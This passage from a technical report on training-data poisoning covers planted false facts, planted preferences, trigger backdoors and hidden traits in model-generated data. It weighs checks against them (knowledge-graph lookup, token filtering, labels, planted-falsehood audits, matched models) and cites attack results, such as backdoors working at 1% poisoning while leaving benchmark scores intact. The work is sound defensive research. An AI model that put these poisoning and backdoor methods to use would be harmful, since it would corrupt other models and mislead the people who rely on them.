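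The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, pretraining should be largely safe from the effect, and the risk would be in fine-tuning on data that another model generated. A record of which model produced each file would then be more useful than any check of its contents.

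Backdoors are the better-established danger, and the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues didn't depend on any false statement. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests a subtler attack, in which poisoned fine-tuning data biases a model on one chosen task and leaves it normal elsewhere. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack worked more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 open models, each measured in the setup where it was most vulnerable. The bias spilled over into other tasks less than 0.5% of the time, and scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one point. One per cent is an enormous share of a pretraining corpus, but not of a fine-tuning set that a developer has collected from several outside suppliers.

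Developers can't find such attacks by checking facts, so they have to test the trained model, which for backdoors means looking for an unknown trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models to measure how well people can find these triggers. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. Developers testing their own models have an easier task because they can search the training data for suspicious phrases. They could also train a small comparison model without the documents they distrust. But they have to guess what the bad behaviour might be, and the models in the benchmark work normally until the trigger appears.

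Tests for planted facts have a similar weakness, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still be affected. Tian and Rizoiu trained two small models on 500 false statements per capital, half as many as in their main experiment. When asked directly, each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the guessing game, the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, 26 of which involved those 15 cases. The larger model switched on 18 boards, 12 of which involved its 15 cases.

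In the bushfire runs, Tian and Rizoiu asked models how many people the police had charged over deliberately lit fires. The true figure is 24. Early in training on the false posts, 22 of 48 replies gave the planted number, 183. By the end only 3 did, but the models gave other large numbers instead. Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100, and wrong results on these two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text gave 68 wrong results, so the false posts explain only part of the errors.

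Questions about the consequences of a claim make a better test. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether the answers reflected the wrong temperature. A developer could do the same for drug doses or election rules, and could test for preferences by swapping company names, as Graf and colleagues did. Both tests require knowing which claim to test, so they would miss claims that nobody would think to ask about, such as the one about the waterworks.

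The table matches each kind of manipulation to the checks discussed so far. A check listed in the middle column has some chance of working but may not be reliable.

| Manipulation | Checks that can catch it | Checks that can't |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about a fact in the graph | Graph lookup, or a search of trusted text | Quality filters and standard benchmarks |
| False claim about a new event, an obscure person or a local matter | A search of trusted text, if any covers the subject | Graph lookup |
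| Planted preference | Separate handling of comments, signs of coordination, or tests with swapped names | Graph lookup and ordinary fact-checking |
| Blame or forecast | Source records and signs of coordination | Graph lookup, except for any false facts given as reasons |
| Misleading half-truth | A check for omitted context | Graph lookup, which may mark it as supported |
| Many harmless details that add up | Reading the dataset as a whole, or broad tests of the model's behaviour | Any check of one statement at a time |
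| Backdoor with a trigger | A search for the trigger in the model or its training data | Graph lookup and standard benchmarks |
| Hidden pattern in model-generated data | Records of which model generated the data, or tests for the trait | Any check that looks for false statements |

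## Handling flagged text and testing the check

A developer can remove a flagged document, cut only the flagged passage, include the document less often, label it, add correct text on the same subject, or send the passage to a person for review. The results of Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment can be used to directly compare keeping, correcting and removing false posts, because training on unrelated text of the same length amounts to removing them.

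| Training text | Answers that claim arson arrests | Wrong results on the number charged |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Unrelated text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

The last column counts figures above 50 or above 100. The true number of people charged was 24. Correcting the posts improved this number more than removing them did, because models that had never seen the posts often guessed 133. Even so, no model gave 24 at the end of training. With three runs per version, the difference between 3 and 1 arson claims means little.

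### Removing a document or cutting a passage

Flagged text has to be removed before training. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals for some countries and trained them further on text that left out those countries. The number of prompts that the models began to answer with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Cutting passages can do less damage than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology intact. They used classifiers to filter out either whole documents or single tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less harm to the models' knowledge of biology. It also removed medical ability more thoroughly. A token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as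 well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

A subject is easier to recognise than a false claim, so these figures don't carry over directly. Cutting probably still has an advantage, since a planted comment often appears below an accurate article. But the rest of the page may repeat the claim, so the developer should run the check again on what remains. For example, if a page states that aspirin cures shingles and adds, "That is why pharmacies recommend it to shingles patients," cutting the first sentence leaves the falsehood in the second.

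### Changing the balance of true and false text

If a model reads its corpus once, giving flagged documents a tenth of their normal weight means keeping one in ten. This leaves a tenth of the planted text if the check flags all of it. Deleting every flagged document leaves the same amount if the check has a recall of 90%. Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that a tenfold cut can have little effect. In their raw model with 709 million parameters, reducing planted text from 0.01% to 0.001% of the tokens lowered its effect by 37%, compared with 68% in the smallest model.

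The ratio of true to false statements also matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one rule and made up 80% of the text, the models preferred the wrong solution in 90% of pairs. At 60%, they preferred it in 72% of pairs, and at 50% they had no clear preference. Adding correct text should therefore help most on subjects with little coverage, where a few pages can change the ratio.

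Adding it after training is riskier, as Tian and Rizoiu's capital-guessing game showed. Their corrected models picked the planted city on only 25 of 825 boards, but on 696 boards they chose wrongly even though they preferred the right capital in all five direct wordings. In other experiments, Llama and Gemma models that had never learned the falsehoods also got worse at the game after the extra training, so some of the damage came from the training itself.

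A developer could instead adjust the amount of correct text during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, did this with facts about fictional entities. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and changed how often they would appear. The finished model answered 25% of the related questions correctly. Nobody seems to have tried this with facts contradicted by planted text.

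### Labels instead of deletion

Labeling flagged text keeps it available, so a model could still learn that people make the claim. Labeling also makes mistakes easier to undo. The difficulty is getting the model to treat the label as a reason for doubt.

Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a warning that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked about a document, the models could recognise from the warning that it was false, but they still learned the claim from it.

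The evidence is better for labels whose meaning the model has had a chance to learn. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced famous people's names with invented aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias was. Each statement carried one of two random tags. In the first round of training, statements with the "reliable" tag agreed with other training text about the person, and those with the other tag did not. In the second round, the model learned more from new statements with the reliable tag.

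The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. In one test, the model learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain.

These two results may not conflict. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, no other training text showed that claims under the warning tended to be wrong. A developer could provide such evidence by using labels throughout pretraining, but no one has tested whether that would stop a model from learning a plausible planted claim.

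Source tags can also help, even if no one rates the sources. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each page's web address comes before its text for the first 90% of training. The paper reports better results on several tasks, mainly because the addresses group documents by source. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training data was junk, which greatly reduced how much useful knowledge models stored. Adding a special tag to the useful data made this reduction smaller. However, the junk consisted of unrelated random facts, so the result may not apply to planted claims, which contradict true ones.

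Labels also have drawbacks. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with source information did worse when prompts were short. Reliability ratings can also be wrong or manipulated. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that these ratings should not determine a verdict, partly because people can reasonably dispute them.

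On current evidence, adding a warning label to a dangerous claim is a poor substitute for removing it once a person has confirmed that it is false. In doubtful cases, the developer can leave the text unchanged and keep the label in its own records. The label then has no effect on the model, but it makes the passage easy to find if better evidence turns up.

### What a developer loses by deleting too much

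In the earlier staged medical example, deleting every document left after the last stage would remove 160,000 documents to catch 235 planted ones. That is only 0.0016% of the corpus, which hardly matters as a quantity, but the deletions would be concentrated on subjects where sources disagree with the graph.

Some of those sources would be right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A medical graph from that time would have contradicted Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium was often responsible, so the check would have removed the best evidence that the graph was wrong. Removing such evidence makes a graph's error more harmful, because the model then trains on text that almost unanimously repeats it. Krestnikov's results give little reason to expect the model to resist a consistent error.

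The advice in old medical books may be dangerous today, but a model trained without it could not explain what doctors once believed. Adding dates or labels to these books makes more sense than deleting them.

Deleting debunkings along with the claims they quote could leave a model unable to answer someone who repeats the claim. Rathi and Radford cite studies in which removing toxic text from training made it harder to teach models how to respond to toxic requests. But their own models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. Refusing a question, though, takes less knowledge than explaining why a supposed cure doesn't work.

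A human reviewer can recognize when flagged text is debunking a falsehood or when the graph's entry is outdated, but review only affects what the model learns through what is done with the text afterward. Nobody seems to have compared models trained with and without human review of flagged text. Reviewers should see claims in groups, along with the graph's entry and a few of the full pages they came from.

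### Planting known falsehoods

To find out how well the whole check works, a developer can plant false statements in a copy of the corpus and count how many it catches. The planted texts should go in before the ordinary filters, with a record of which ones reach the check. The people who write them should not know its thresholds, and nobody should use the same statements to tune it. They should cover a wide range:

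| What to vary | Examples |
|---|---|
| Topic | Drug doses, side effects, biographies, local events |
| Type of falsehood | Wrong name, wrong relation, missing condition |
| Graph coverage | A conflicting entry, both entities but no conflict, or a missing entity |
| Wording | A plain statement, "many doctors say", or a sentence that refers to the drug as "it" |
| Location | A comment, a fake article, or an altered encyclopaedia page |
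| Number of documents per claim | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 |

Wording affects what the trained model does as well as what the check catches. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. More variety barely changed the models' answers to direct questions, but it made the models much more likely to use the false claim in other tasks. A test that plants a thousand near-copies of one sentence would therefore understate the damage a careful attacker could do.

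The main score should be recall at a fixed review budget, meaning the share of planted passages that reviewers find when they can read only a set number of passages. Suppose 10 million passages include 1,000 planted ones, and reviewers can read 10,000. A check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags about 100,900 passages. If reviewers pick from these at random, they will find about 89 planted ones. A check with 60% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate flags only about 1,600, so reviewers can read them all and find 600 planted ones.

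The false-positive rate must be measured on unaltered text. People should review a random sample of the flags in that text and sort them into sound statements, honest errors and possible planting. Fact-checks, historical documents and new research each need a separate sample, because an average over the whole corpus could hide a high false-positive rate in any of them.

### How many statements to plant

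If the check misses a share m of planted statements, the chance that it catches all n planted statements in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so catching all 300 would put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other small rates, the test needs about 3 / m statements, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

A perfect result is unlikely, given the recall of the systems described earlier. If the check caught 69 of the 300, its estimated recall would be 23%, plus or minus about 5 points, which is precise enough to show that the check needs work.

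The 300 statements must be independent tests. Thirty wordings of each of ten claims would give much less information, because one gap in the graph could make the check miss all thirty wordings of a claim. If the results within each claim had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 texts would give only as much information as about 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or 19, independent ones. Catching every text would put an upper limit of about 15% on the miss rate. The limit also applies only to the mix of statements tested. With 60 statements on each of five topics, catching all 60 on a topic would put the limit for that topic at about 5%.

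### Why swapped names make an easy test

Researchers often create false triples by replacing a name in a true triple from the graph. The graph then contains the true version, so the test never includes facts missing from the graph. If the check starts from triples, the test also skips extraction and linking. Both simplifications helped Alber and colleagues' screen achieve near-perfect results on shuffled triples.

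Random replacements also tend to be implausible and are often the wrong type of entity, whereas an attacker would name a real drug. Swapping names doesn't test whether the check catches false relations like the one in the bushfire posts.

Random swaps can also make the trained model look safer. Krestnikov gave small models each maths problem twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right solution and the rest to all possible wrong solutions combined. When the errors followed one consistent rule, the right solution got 48.8%, close to even. Real campaigns usually repeat the same claim, so a test should repeat its false claims too.

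### Comparing matched models

Recall alone doesn't show how much the check protects a model, as the figures from Graf and colleagues suggest. The developer therefore needs to train small models that differ only in their data. Five versions of the corpus would answer the main questions:

1. The clean corpus.
2. The clean corpus again, with a different random seed, to show how much results vary by chance.
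3. The corpus with planted text.
4. The planted corpus after the check.
5. The clean corpus after the check, to show what the check removes that the model needed.

All five models should train on the same number of tokens, with neutral text replacing anything removed, because training can lower a model's scores even when the text is true. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on false capitals, and its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 4.39 points. A matched model trained on true capitals lost almost as much, so the false statements accounted for only 0.31 points of the drop.

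Suppose the planted claims appear in 5% of the models' answers after training on clean data, 40% after training on data with the planted text, and 12% after training on that same data once the check has been applied. The check has then prevented (40 − 12) / (40 − 5), or 80%, of the planting's effect.

The questions should be asked in several formats. After Churina and colleagues taught a model that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, it gave the false answer to direct and true-or-false questions, but often gave malformed replies to yes-or-no questions. Other languages are also worth testing. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents in English and found the same beliefs when they asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, while Churina and colleagues found weaker transfer to Russian.

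If the test compares probabilities, it should use the same list of wrong answers for every model. In Krestnikov's experiment with random errors, the right solution had 77.6% of the probability when compared only with the one wrong solution in the training data, but 59.0% when compared with the full list. The developer should also test each model before and after instruction tuning, since tuning can hide much of the effect.

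Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in about nine hours on four machines with H100 chips. If each machine had eight chips, that is 288 GPU-hours, or just under $600 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Training all five versions three times would cost about $8,600.

One training run can test many claims at once. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten experiments in a single run by changing 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens, and reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. They used short continued-training runs to check that the experiments didn't interfere with each other. They also found that the model largely forgot test questions that appeared only four times. Planted texts should therefore be spread throughout training, and some placed near the end should be tested separately.

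### Records for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer should be able to trace a deletion back to the graph entry and the rule behind it. RAND lists a machine-learning bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a model, among the tools for tracking data. For a knowledge-graph check, the reviewer should ask for these records:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Graph version | Release date, file hash, and any entries that the developer added or changed |
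| Coverage | Share of sampled true statements that the graph contains or implies, by relation, topic and language |
| Thresholds | Each value, who chose it, and whether they did so before the final test |
| Actions | Documents removed, cut, reweighted or labelled, by source, topic and language |
| Overrides | Original verdict, new verdict, reviewer and reason |
| Audit results | Every planted statement and its outcome, false alarms on untouched text, and scores for the matched models |
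| Originals | Copies of all removed or altered text |

Tracking how often reviewers override the check for each type of fact can reveal faults that don't show up in the overall scores. If reviewers reversed 40% of the contradictions flagged about drug side effects but only 2% of those about birthplaces, the developer should look at the graph's side-effect entries and how the software maps sentences to them.

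The reviewer should also rerun the check on a sample and compare the verdicts. That may become impossible if the check depends on a model hosted by another company. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* reports that a hosted service stopped offering one of the study's base models for training, and describes a plan to release the saved predictions so that others can still reproduce the results. A developer should therefore save the extracted claims, links and verdicts for each flagged passage, along with the exact model version and prompt.
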